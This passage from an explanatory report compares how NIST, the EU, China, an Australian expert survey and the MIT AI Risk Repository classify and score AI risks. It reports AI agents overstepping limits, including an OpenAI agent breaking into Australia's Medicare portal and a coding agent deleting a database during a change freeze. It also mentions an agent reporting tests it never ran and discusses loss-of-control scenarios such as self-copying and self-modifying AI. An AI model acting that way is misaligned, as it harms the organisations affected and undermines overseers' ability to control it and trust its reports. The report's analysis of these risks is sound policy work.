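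The grouping into three works less well. NIST classifies excessive trust in AI as misuse, although a doctor who trusts a chatbot too much doesn't mean any harm. Data privacy is in all three groups, and NIST acknowledges that some of the risks belong to more than one.

Tags can only refer to risks on the list, which NIST limited to those for which there was already evidence in 2024. It deliberately excluded "speculative" risks that might come with more advanced systems. Loss of control is not among the 12. NIST suggests making sure that people can deactivate a generative AI system when necessary, one of the most obvious precautions against losing control of it, but tagged this action with information security and value chain. Unemployment has no tag either. The profile mentions effects on labour markets as an example of harm beyond any single organisation, and a company that uses the list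 to manage its own systems could do little about them.

This rule kept guesswork off the list, but it also made the list go out of date quickly. The entry on weapons, for instance, still relies on early studies that found AI to be of little benefit in planning a biological attack. The agency is now addressing AI agents that exceed their instructions, but in its guidance on incidents rather than in the list of risks. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency may divide this guidance into one part on cyber security incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It also plans voluntary principles for incidents in which highly capable agents go beyond their task during training or testing, roughly as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

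### Categories that depend on who is in government

Politics as well as evidence has influenced NIST's categories. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its general framework. These subjects are close to three of the profile's 12 risks: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. As described on the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the instruction doesn't mention the profile.

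A year later NIST had not carried out the instruction in the published text. In July 2026 the "govern" function in the online version of the *AI Risk Management Framework* still included giving priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when managing AI risks. The 2024 profile was still available from the framework's main page in June. In August NIST still described the revision as in progress. The revised version may go further than the instruction, or it may keep some of the same concerns under other names.

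The administration presented the change as a defence of free speech and objectivity, without claiming that AI no longer produced false information or used electricity. The decisions to include these harms and later to remove them were both about which harms a federal agency should ask companies to look for. A company that uses the framework as a checklist may stop looking for a harm after NIST deletes it, even though the harm is as likely as before. But politics doesn't determine everything on such lists. Concern about AI-assisted biological weapons, for instance, has continued under the new administration.

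On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new documents. Existing laws and documents keep the old term, and for now the new one covers the same systems. On 9 November NIST (2026) announced a draft "SI report" that classifies attacks on "Agentic SI Systems".

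The new name doesn't change anybody's duties, but it will make American documents harder to compare with others. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. Under the order, "super intelligence" also includes a program that predicts tomorrow's demand for electricity. Someone who later searches American risk assessments for the term to find out how seriously officials took loss of control will get many results about ordinary software.

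### How the EU sorts uses of AI

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly classifies uses of AI. It bans a few, such as rating people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated situations. High-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or running safety equipment in a power network, are legal, but the companies involved have to meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For limited-risk uses, companies mainly have to be open about the AI, for example by telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. The remaining uses, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk and have almost no new duties.

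The same language model can therefore appear in several tiers. Its risk is minimal when a publisher uses it to summarise novels, but high when an employer uses it to choose whom to interview.

This approach doesn't help much with dangers that come from the model itself. A developer can't foresee everything customers will do with a general-purpose model, and a criminal who uses one to plan an attack won't report that use as high-risk. The Act therefore has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that arises specifically from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

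The two sets of rules can apply to the same product. If a software company builds a recruitment program on one of these models, the company has to meet the high-risk requirements, while the model's provider deals with systemic risks. The company is mainly responsible for addressing a biased ranking of applicants. If the same model could also explain how to make a nerve agent, the provider would have to address that risk, whether or not anyone used the model for recruitment.

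### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The AI Act defines systemic risk but leaves providers to work out how they should assess it. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, which independent experts had drafted, to help them comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a provider that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and show by other means that it does. Signatories must always assess four risks:

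- CBRN: the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more severe.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyber attacks, for example on essential services.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

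Three of these mainly concern misuse, although the CBRN category also includes accidents. The Code defines loss of control more broadly than the Safety Report does. Under the Safety Report, the AI agent that broke into the medicine supplier's system would be only a reliability failure if engineers stopped it within an hour. Under the Code, the engineers had arguably lost the ability to direct the agent reliably, even though they could still switch it off. A provider and a government adviser could therefore agree on the facts of the incident but disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

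The provider also has to look for systemic risks that the Code doesn't name. It starts by listing a broad range of possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to mental health, discrimination, threats to economic security and the concentration of power. The provider then considers what is known about its own model and similar ones, including past incidents. It checks each risk against the legal definition, under which a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products that use the model. For each risk that meets the definition, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

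The example of job loss shows how much judgement this leaves to the provider. Suppose a provider fears that its model will put many translators out of work. It might conclude that this threatens economic security and assess the risk in full. Or it might argue that cheaper, less capable models also translate well, so the harm isn't specific to the most capable ones. The Code would then require nothing more on that risk. A provider can't exclude CBRN risks in this way, even if it expects its model to be harmless.

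Once a risk counts as systemic, the provider has to test the model for it and estimate the probability and severity of harm, using a score or a matrix if it chooses. This is the closest any of the three lists comes to the British register, except that the model's developer does the scoring. The provider also decides in advance what level of risk it will accept. For the four named risks, it must define measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For the remaining risks, it can use other criteria if capability levels aren't suitable. If the risk is too high, the provider has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold back its release. It then explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

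Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm, not on the category of risk. A provider must make a first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days if it is involved in a death. The provider therefore doesn't have to find out whether a criminal or a malfunction caused a blackout before reporting it.

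Naming four risks, all of which could do very widespread damage, prevents a provider under commercial pressure from simply arguing them away. But it leaves other risks to the provider's own judgement. The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, also named large-scale discrimination, which the drafters later moved to the examples that providers should consider. Discrimination in recruitment or lending can still lead to duties through the AI Act's tiers. But if a bias affects millions of ordinary conversations outside high-risk settings, it could easily happen that no one has to assess it.

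### China's framework and its emergency plan

China's official list has changed more between editions than those of NIST and the European Union. A national standards committee on cyber security published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, and Chinese agencies released version 2.0 a year later. Version 1.0 divided risks into two main categories. Inherent risks came from models, data and computer systems, and included unexplainable decisions and poisoned training data. Application risks came from what people did with AI, such as cyber attacks, crime and the manipulation of opinion.

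Version 2.0 kept both categories and added a third, derivative risks, which covers the wider consequences of using AI. These include disruption to employment, the consumption of energy and other resources, emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots, and AI that escapes human control. The 2024 version had already warned that AI might copy itself and compete with people for control, but listed this among ethical risks of application. It mentioned changes to employment only briefly, in a passage about the social order, whereas version 2.0 gives them an entry.

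The new edition also covers the risks of open-source models in more detail, since a flaw in a model that anyone can download may spread to many products. It warns more explicitly that extremists could obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also introduces a way to grade risks by the setting in which people use AI, the system's level of intelligence and the number of people it affects. A mistake by a weak system used in every hospital could therefore rank above the same mistake by a stronger system used in a single laboratory.

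The Chinese list is unusual in placing loss of control next to unemployment. The Safety Report classes loss of control as a malfunction, which suggests that engineers should fix it. The Chinese list treats it as a derivative risk, which makes it look more like a result of how much a society depends on AI. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the Chinese one makes it less clear who should act first.

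*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written for the World Internet Conference by a group largely from Chinese institutions, sorts the same dangers by their effects into five areas: crime and other misuse, false information, critical systems, slow effects on society, and catastrophe. It finds that the first three already do considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood. It recommends rapid containment for harm that spreads quickly, long-term monitoring for gradual harm, and tests and shutdown options before release where the damage might be irreversible. This resembles the British distinction between acute and chronic risks, with a separate response for irreversible harm. The report doesn't represent the position of any government.

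China's framework is guidance, and most binding duties come from narrower rules. A 2024 standard lists 31 risks that generative AI services must control in their training data and output, including gender discrimination and the promotion of ethnic hatred. Other rules forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. Such categories protect the government from criticism as well as the public from harm, so a longer list is not necessarily better.

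China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, also mentions AI safety as a risk to prepare for, alongside others such as epidemics and cyber attacks. But the plan still divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to social order, with no separate class for AI. If an AI system caused a blackout, officials could presumably treat it as an accident and use existing procedures. Britain has so far included AI in its emergency planning mainly as something that worsens other risks. Neither country has published a detailed scenario for an AI emergency.

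### What three jurisdictions had in common in 2024

For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), researchers from Virtue AI, Stanford and several other institutions tried to put official and corporate lists into one vocabulary. They collected eight government policies, two from the EU, one from the United States and five from China, along with 16 policies from nine AI developers. They read every line, extracted each risk that a policy mentioned and combined different wordings of the same idea. The work was manual because they were worried that a language model would invent risks. They then grouped similar risks from the bottom up into a taxonomy with four levels:

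| Level | Number of categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | System and operational risks |
| 2 | 16 | Operational misuse |
| 3 | 45 | Advice in heavily regulated industries |
| 4 | 314 | Unqualified advice on accounting |

Much of the total of 314 risks comes from multiplication. The researchers combined three types of discriminatory activity with each of 20 characteristics, such as age and religion, to produce 60 risks. They produced another 72 privacy risks in a similar way. Together these account for 132 of the 314, or 42%. If they had listed the activities and the characteristics separately, discrimination would have had 23 entries instead of 60, with no loss of information. The number of categories in a taxonomy is therefore a poor measure of how much of the danger it covers.

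The choice of documents also affects the taxonomy. The researchers left out the policies in which companies promise to restrict a model if it shows dangerous abilities, because they wanted prohibitions they could compare with the law. Those policies are the company documents most concerned with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The taxonomy has a category for unsafe autonomous operation, but most of it covers forbidden content and violations of rights.

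At level 3, the researchers found 23 of the 45 categories in EU policies and 23 in Chinese ones. For the United States, they give 20 in one place and 16 in another. They say all three jurisdictions share seven categories but then list ten, including automated decisions, discrimination, privacy violations and unfair market practices. They describe this overlap as a global consensus on some of the most pressing risks.

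That is a generous reading. If each jurisdiction had picked its categories at random from the 45, all three would have shared four or five. Ten shared categories is well above that, but seven is not much higher. Many of the EU categories also come from passages that explain a law's purpose and require nothing. Only seven of the EU's 23 categories have mandatory requirements under the AI Act.

The three jurisdictions agree on some specific risks. For automated decisions, all of them mention biased algorithms, lack of human oversight and mistakes. Their policies also all cover political harm, but the similarity is superficial. The specific risks in Western policies include discouraging people from voting, while those in Chinese policies include subverting the authority of the state. A model that refused every request related to one set of risks might still answer every request related to the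 other.

The comparison also dates from mid-2024, before the AI Act entered into force and before the Code of Practice was drafted or China's framework was published. The only American policy in the study was President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, so the overlap between the three jurisdictions no longer exists in the form the researchers measured. The order was also the only one of the 24 policies to include harm to workers, such as intrusive monitoring and disruption of the labour force. China has since added employment to its framework.

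### Five threats on the three lists

A company that operates in all three places has to match the categories in one list to those in the others. Testing whether its model helps people find software flaws is useful for all three, because each list has a category for cyber attacks. Testing whether the model resists shutdown is essential in the EU and relevant in China, but NIST's profile has no separate category for it. None of the lists was written around the five threats below, so some matches are approximate.

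| Threat | NIST profile (2024) | EU Code of Practice (2025) | China's framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Information security | Named risk, if attacks are large and sophisticated | Application risk |
| Biological misuse | CBRN information or capabilities | Named risk | Application risk |
| Loss of control | No category | Named risk | Derivative risk |
| Disinformation | Information integrity | Named risk if it is large-scale manipulation; otherwise the provider decides | Application risk |
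| Job loss | No category | Not named; the provider decides | Derivative risk |

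## Australia: five AI threats scored with a national-risk method

NIST, the European Union and the Chinese agencies name AI risks but publish no estimates of how likely each one is. In August 2025 the Australian charity Good Ancestors published such estimates for five AI threats in its *AI Legislation Stress Test*. It used the British risk register's method and had 64 experts score the threats. By their estimates, losing control of an AI system is a risk comparable to a pandemic, though the comparison is weaker than it looks.

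The Australian government had proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI. The Productivity Commission, which advises it on economic policy, wanted ministers to pause these until they had reviewed the gaps in existing law, according to Michael West Media's *Clamps on AI could mire Australia in productivity mud*. The charity Good Ancestors offered its survey as an analysis of those gaps. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) summarises the charity's case. It accepts that the medicines regulator can deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft, but argues that nobody is responsible for general-purpose AI. Good Ancestors says it used the British method because Australia has no national risk assessment of its own.

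### Five threats with blurred edges

Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to a government consultation on cyber security, defines the five threats and gives an example of each:

| Threat | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | An AI agent pursues the intended goal incompetently | An agent reports the results of security tests that it never ran |
| Unauthorised AI behaviour | An agent competently pursues a goal that its user did not intend, or exceeds its authority | An agent doing market research breaks into confidential databases |
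| Open-weight model misuse | People remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download, and use it to do harm | Hackers strip the protections from a model that is good at cyber attacks |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model gives people specialised knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon | A beginner gets detailed guidance on advanced hacking |
| Loss of control | An AI system escapes human control, for example by copying or improving itself | A system changes its own code so that people can no longer understand or control it |

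Open-weight misuse and access to dangerous capabilities are both forms of misuse, and the other three threats are malfunctions. None of the five covers societal harm, such as unemployment. Splitting ordinary malfunctions into incompetence and overreach is useful because a company can catch an incompetent agent by checking its work but has to stop an overreaching one by limiting its access.

Real incidents can fit more than one category. In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's database. Good Ancestors classifies this as a blunder, under unreliable actions, but the agent acted without permission and while the company had frozen all changes, so the incident fits the definition of unauthorised behaviour at least as well.

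The two misuse threats overlap even more. Good Ancestors cites research in which open-weight models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests before the researchers removed their safeguards and about 95% afterwards. Someone who used such a model to learn how to grow a virus would be both misusing an open-weight model and gaining access to a dangerous capability. Adding the scores for the five threats would therefore count some disasters twice.

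### What the experts had to estimate

The 64 participants had backgrounds in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. They came from universities, law firms and AI companies, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the press release for the Stress Test. For each threat they judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be if it occurred. The severity scale was:

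| Rating | Deaths | Or economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1–8 | Below A$20 million |
| Moderate | 9–40 | A$20–200 million |
| Significant | 41–200 | A$200 million to A$2 billion |
| Severe | 201–1,000 | A$2–20 billion |
| Catastrophic | Above 1,000 | Above A$20 billion |

The death figures match those for the five impact levels in the British register. Meeting the threshold in either column is enough for a rating, so a cyber attack that costs A$3 billion and kills nobody is "severe". The threshold for moderate harm is low for a national risk assessment, since a serious data breach at one large company can cost more than A$20 million.

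Good Ancestors and its authors published these results:

| Threat | Likelihood of at least moderate harm (median) | Experts who rated that harm likely (55% or more) | Experts who expected at least significant severity | Experts who found current measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | "Likely or probable" | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised AI behaviour | 40–50% | 47% | 43% | 80% |
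| Open-weight model misuse | "Likely or probable" | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 40–50% | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 10–20% | 18% | 74% | 93% |

(The band for unauthorised behaviour follows from the press release, which puts four of the five threats at "realistic probability" or "likely".)

Most experts expected unreliable agents to cause harm, but fewer than half thought the harm would be worse than moderate. Loss of control was rated the least likely of the five threats, but its median severity was "catastrophic", the top category. Only 54% of the experts chose that category, and the median would have fallen to "severe" if three or four of them had chosen "severe" instead.

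The experts also disagreed considerably, which the medians don't show. Almost a fifth thought loss of control would more likely than not cause at least moderate harm by 2030, while the median expert put the chance at 10–20%. The authors call this "far from a remote chance". On British officials' scale of probability terms, 10–20% is "highly unlikely", although "remote chance" means something even less likely.

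The experts chose access to dangerous capabilities as the threat the government should deal with first, although it was neither the most likely nor the most severe of the five. The choice makes sense if they weighed both scores together. But this entry combines cyber attacks with biological weapons, and the two may have contributed to different scores. Criminals who use a chatbot to plan a cyber attack could easily cause A$20 million of damage, which would raise the likelihood score. A homemade biological weapon is much less likely but could kill a thousand people, which would raise the severity score. An expert who had both in mind could therefore rate the entry high on likelihood and severity without believing that any single event was both likely and severe.

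### Does loss of control belong beside a pandemic?

Using the British assessment as a benchmark, the paper concludes that loss of control is comparable to pandemics in likelihood and consequence. On the British scale, a likelihood of 10–20% falls in the 5–25% band, which scores 4, and a catastrophic impact scores 5. The unknown-pathogen pandemic in the 2026 register has the same scores. The paper places the other AI threats near attacks on critical infrastructure or large chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and ranks all five above terrorist attacks on public transport.

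However, the British likelihood and severity scores for a pandemic describe the same scenario, the reasonable worst case. In the Australian survey, the likelihood is the chance of at least nine deaths or A$20 million in costs, while the severity is what might happen if the threat did cause harm. That likelihood applies to that severity only if the experts gave the severity they would normally expect. If they gave the worst outcome they could imagine, the catastrophe is less likely than the table suggests. For example, if an expert sees a 15% chance that loss of control causes at least moderate harm, and thinks one such case in five would kill more than 1,000 people, the chance of the catastrophe is 3%. That scores 3 on the British scale, one row below the pandemic.

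The periods differ too. Good Ancestors asked about the next five years for every threat, but British officials use two years for deliberate attacks. If the yearly chance stayed constant, a 40–50% chance over five years would become about 18–24% over two, and the likelihood score for access to dangerous capabilities would drop from 5 to 4. The yearly chance probably rises as AI models improve, which would make the two-year figure even lower.

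The Australian scores are also too low for a comparison of national hardship, because Australia has about 28 million people and Britain about 69 million. Relative to population, 1,000 deaths in Australia are equivalent to roughly 2,500 in Britain. But the top category has no upper limit, so an AI accident that killed 1,100 people would get the same score as a pandemic that killed hundreds of thousands.

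The scores also come from different kinds of raters. British officials can use secret intelligence when they score an attack, whereas Good Ancestors surveyed people outside government, most of whom presumably had no access to it. The comparison therefore gives the Australian government a reason to do its own assessment, but it doesn't establish that AI is as dangerous as a pandemic. Comparisons among the five threats are more reliable, because the same people rated all of them on the same scale.

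### Who asked, and who answered

Good Ancestors campaigns for AI regulation, so it is not a neutral party. It helps to organise Australians for AI Safety, the campaign that released the Stress Test to the press. Before the 2025 federal election, the campaign graded the political parties on whether they supported an Australian AI Act and an AI safety institute, according to its *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The Stress Test then found that Australia needed an AI Act, and ten days later Good Ancestors' submission put the institute and the Act at the top of its recommendations.

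An advocate can run a fair survey, and the experts supplied the ratings, but the charity chose the threats, worded the definitions and decided what to emphasise. In its press release, for example, the charity reported that 42% of experts estimated that access to dangerous capabilities would kill over 1,000 Australians a year, or cost over A$20 billion, unless the government regulates effectively. Those experts were rating how severe the harm could be if it occurred. Only a third of participants thought that even moderate harm was likely.

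The choice of participants matters at least as much. People who already worry about advanced AI are more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it, and some of the contributors work on AI safety, including one who heads AI safety at the organisation Arcadia Impact and another who studies AI governance at MIT. They know the subject well, but they may share assumptions that an economist or an engineer at a power company would question. A larger sample doesn't remove this problem by itself, though the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* drew on a wider range of more than 270 experts, including people from large companies and national governments.

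Even a balanced group would have had few cases to learn from in August 2025. AI agents had failed in documented cases, and criminals had used Anthropic's Claude for extortion, but nobody had seen a large-scale loss of control. An estimate of 10–20% for such an event therefore summarizes informed opinion.

The finding on current measures depends less on guesses about the future than the other estimates do. Between 78% and 93% of the experts called these measures inadequate. According to Good Ancestors, no Australian law obliged developers to test a model for knowledge of weapons, and a lawyer can check this claim. Whether the gap is dangerous depends on the other estimates. Regulators and security agencies also have access to the method, definitions and scenarios, and could repeat the exercise with different experts and secret information.

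### From an advisory institute to a regulator

The government initially accepted half of what the campaign wanted. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the mandatory rules for high-risk AI that the government had proposed earlier, as the Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* reports. The plan set up an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million, but only to monitor harms and give advice, without legal powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Existing regulators would continue to enforce existing laws. The plan also partly addresses the complaint that nobody is in charge. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* names the Department of Home Affairs as the lead on national security policy for AI and the coordinator of a group of agencies on AI and synthetic biology.

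In July 2026 the government announced a national AI framework covering copyright, education, the workforce and energy, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). These are mostly societal concerns that the Stress Test had left out. The institute's first publication, a month later, was closer to the charity's list. It deals with AI agents that interact across several organisations, none of which can see or control the whole risk, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

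By then a case of unauthorised behaviour had already occurred in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the health statistics portal of Medicare, the public insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct consequences as minor. It therefore probably fell short of moderate harm and would not count towards the experts' forecast, although it is the kind of event they had in mind.

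On 10 November 2026 the government announced that it would make safety and security protections mandatory for frontier AI companies, with a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the proposed duties. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation by the AI Safety Institute, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. Ministers also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, including one to consider changes to criminal law. One option is a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm.

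These plans are similar to what Good Ancestors had asked for. But the government announced them on the same day it released the review's recommendations, so the break-in is a more likely cause than a survey from fifteen months earlier.

The number of the five threats that the new rules will cover depends on details the government has not yet settled, including which models count as frontier AI and when the duties begin. Independent evaluation could reveal dangerous knowledge in a new model, and incident reports would help with agents that exceed their authority. Misuse of open-weight models is harder to regulate. If the rules apply only to the most advanced models of companies operating in Australia, they may not cover an older model that a foreign developer has put online.

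## Finer classifications from research: the MIT repository and probabilistic risk assessment

The five threats in the Australian survey were broad enough to overlap, and other researchers have tried to divide AI risks more finely. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland sorted the categories from 74 existing lists into 24 types. Later, 272 experts estimated the chance that each type would lead to a catastrophe by 2030. A separate group adapted a method from the nuclear industry, in which assessors trace each risk step by step from an AI system's abilities to a particular harm. Finer categories make it clearer what an expert is estimating, but they still overlap, and someone who combines the estimates carelessly can conclude that an AI catastrophe is almost certain.

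### Seventy-four lists in one database

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that people use one word for different risks and different words for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, may refer to a chatbot repeating personal details from its training data or to a government watching its citizens.

The researchers looked for documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. They excluded documents about a single industry or type of risk, and those not in English, which they lacked the resources to translate. Their main search in April 2024 and its follow-up produced 17,288 records. Software used the researchers' choices to predict which records were likely to be relevant and showed them those first. They stopped after screening 7,945, when they were no longer finding relevant ones, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43.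 By December 2025 they had added 31 more on the advice of experts and authors.

They copied 1,725 risks word for word from these 74 documents. Like the 314 categories of the AIR 2024 taxonomy, this total is not a count of separate dangers, because many documents list the same ones.

To sort the risks, the team started with an existing taxonomy, changed it wherever the risks didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. They did this twice because some documents described how a risk arises, while others described the harm. The result is a causal taxonomy and a domain taxonomy.

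The causal taxonomy has three factors, each with three options:

| Factor | Options, with the share of risks under each |
|---|---|
| Entity: who or what causes the harm | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 21% |
| Intent: whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

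"Other" includes unclear descriptions and cases where people and AI cause harm together, such as a doctor who follows a chatbot's bad advice.

The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains:

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems |
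| 3. Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; cyber attacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and scams |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
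| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI that pursues its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Multi-agent risks" come from AI systems that interact with each other, for instance when a failure in one spreads to the rest.

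Slattery and colleagues say that this taxonomy classifies risks by their effects, but several subdomains describe causes. For example, a race between AI companies injures people only if one of them releases something harmful, and that injury also belongs in another subdomain. The taxonomy isn't finer everywhere, since it puts cyber attacks and biological weapons in one subdomain, while NIST and the EU's Code of Practice list them separately.

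The average document covered only eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covered more than 20. Only 7% mentioned multi-agent risks, and only 3% mentioned AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could be harmed. These percentages measure only how often documents mention a risk, so a rarely mentioned risk may still be serious.

### Coding a false story about a polling station

Suppose that on the night before an election, thousands of people in one town read that their polling station has moved. They go to the wrong address and many of them never vote. The table shows how three versions of this story might be coded:

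| What happened | Entity | Intent | Timing | Subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign worker used a language model to write and spread the story | Human | Intentional | After deployment | Disinformation, surveillance and influence |
| A chatbot misread an old notice and gave voters the wrong address | AI | Unintentional | After deployment | False information |
| A saboteur had planted false notices in the chatbot's training data | Human | Intentional | Before deployment | Security weaknesses in AI systems |

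The codes help mainly with prevention, as with the American blackouts. The police might find the campaign worker, but they can do nothing about a chatbot's unintentional error.

The first version could also belong in the misinformation domain. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that AI-generated disinformation fits two domains, and their coders put such risks in whichever seemed most relevant. A researcher who counted only the misinformation domain would therefore miss many risks involving false stories. One person usually coded each risk and discussed unclear cases with the team. The team hasn't yet tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes, which it could do by giving two outsiders the same hundred risks and counting how often they agree.

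Together the two taxonomies have 27 causal combinations and 24 subdomains, which gives 648 possible categories, compared with 95 risks in the whole British register. Writing a worst-case scenario and appointing an owner for each category would be impractical, so the repository is better suited to checking a risk register for gaps than to serving as one. It also has no estimates of likelihood or severity.

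### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts for those estimates for the 24 subdomains. Like RAND's study of laws and policies, this was a Delphi study, so the experts could revise their answers between rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, in September, October and November 2025.

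Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so 163 people rated lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk they divided 100 points between five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over five years. The scale covered ten types of harm, including damage to democracy and privacy. These are the levels for two of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
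|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Below $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make realistic and cost-effective efforts.

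In the first scenario, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The following five had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Experts who rated it | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
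| Weapons and cyber attacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 10% or less |

The intervals show roughly how much the averages might change with a different group of similar experts. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics overlap, so the study gives only weak evidence that dangerous capabilities are more likely to end in catastrophe.

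Mitigations reduced the estimates for every risk, but five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Three of the five are slow harms of the kind the British government calls chronic. An emergency plan would do little about them, and the experts evidently doubted that modest reforms would do enough. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations vague, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another a strict new law.

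The experts in the study also judged who should deal with each risk, a question officials face when they name an owner for a register entry. For nearly all 24 risks, they gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. Because the answer on responsibility was almost the same for every risk, the finer categories would give a prime minister little help in choosing between, for example, the interior ministry and the labour ministry.

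The average estimates for business as usual in the table all fall between 5% and 25%, which scores 4 for likelihood on the British scale. A catastrophe would score 5 for impact. If British officials accepted these estimates and listed the five risks separately, all five would fall in the same box of the matrix as the unknown-pathogen pandemic, so the matrix would not show any difference between them.

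### What a mean severity hides

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, 3.49, although their estimated chances of catastrophe differ by almost five percentage points. *Severity × Likelihood*, a guide from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, explains that the mean is the sum of each severity level's number multiplied by its probability, so very different sets of outcomes can produce the same mean.

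An invented pair of risks makes this easier to see. The first is certain to cause substantial harm, so its mean severity is 3. The second has a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3

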